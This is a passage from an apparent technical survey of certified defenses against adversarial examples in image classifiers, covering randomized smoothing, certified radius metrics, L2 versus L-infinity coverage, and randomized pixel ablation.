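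Classifying an image without computing a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, but 0.15 seconds to classify one using 100 copies. The system abstained on 12% of clean images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to just inside its certified radius, where the top class may have barely half of the votes. The guarantee rules out a wrong answer there, but the system may still abstain.

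*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method whose certificates don't depend on chance, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing for critical uses. This seems too strong, since the model's owner can choose a lower rate. When all copies agree, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies for the same radius. The objection that smoothing takes too much computation overall is harder to answer.

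Clean accuracy also falls as σ grows, from 82.8% to 60.0% in Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results. Certified accuracy needs to be read together with clean accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer certifies all its correct predictions at every radius, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out. The average certified radius, another common measure, is even easier to inflate. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large.

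### How little an L2 radius says about L-infinity

Most attacks in earlier sections have an L-infinity limit, and an L2 certificate covers them only when that limit is very small. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change by a, the L2 norm is a√150,528, or about 388a. A radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees protection only up to a = 0.00129, about 0.33/255, or a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in these ImageNet results.

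CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so the same L-infinity limit converts to a smaller L2 radius. A limit of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues' 2025 system certifies 8.8% of images. DiffPure kept roughly 40% to 50% accuracy at 8/255 in later white-box tests, averaged over random draws. These figures come from different systems and measure different things. Attacks may have missed perturbations that would fool DiffPure, while the L2 certificate also has to cover many perturbations that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids, such as a large change to a few pixels.

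### What random masking can certify

Masking gives a guarantee against an attacker who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden, and take the majority answer. The attacker can influence only the copies in which at least one changed pixel is visible.

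If an image has d pixels, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes m, then the share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is

1 − C(d − m, k)/C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a 784-pixel digit with 50 pixels visible and 8 changed, this is about 41%. The answer is safe if the top class had more than 91% of the votes on the clean digit. As with Gaussian noise, a reconstructor may fill in the hidden pixels before classification without affecting the guarantee.

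Levine and Feizi certified robustness to a median of 8 changed pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. This guarantee requires masks that hide nearly all of the image. If 90% of the pixels stay visible, as with ME-Net's milder masks, a single changed pixel appears in 90% of the copies and the guarantee no longer holds. It also doesn't cover an attacker who changes every pixel slightly.

### Does the randomness make the classifier harder to attack?

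Gao and colleagues proved that restoring accuracy on randomised inputs removes the benefit of randomising. This seems to conflict with the guarantees from smoothing, where higher accuracy on noisy copies gives larger certified radii.

Their example, in which the input is a single number x, shows how both can be true. The undefended classifier outputs the sign of x, and a vote over noisy copies gives the same answer. For x = 1.2 and σ = 1, the noise leaves the sign unchanged with probability Φ(1.2), or 88.5%, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.885) = 1.2. This is the distance from x to the undefended classifier's boundary at 0, so the certificate is correct but measures robustness that the classifier already had. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens for every two-class linear classifier.

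With a nonlinear network, the vote can differ from the classifier's own answer. If f is wrong in a small region close to x, an attacker can fool f by moving the image into that region. Most noisy copies of the moved image land outside the region, so the vote may still be right. Cohen and colleagues found that a smoothed network was substantially more robust than an undefended network of the same design. However, the smoothed network was also trained on noisy images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding noise to a fixed classifier's inputs.

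The benefit seems to come from averaging over nearby inputs, not from keeping the noise secret. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise samples for every prediction, and so still averages over nearby inputs. Under PGD, the two had almost the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies.

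Strong noise also limits how reliably a reconstructor can turn a noisy copy of x + δ back into x + δ, which is the failure Gao and colleagues warn about. At σ = 1 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5, no network can tell noisy copies of x and x + δ apart more than 60% of the time, so none can reliably rebuild both. But the same limit applies to two ordinary images 0.5 apart, so if their correct labels differ, the noise hides that difference too.
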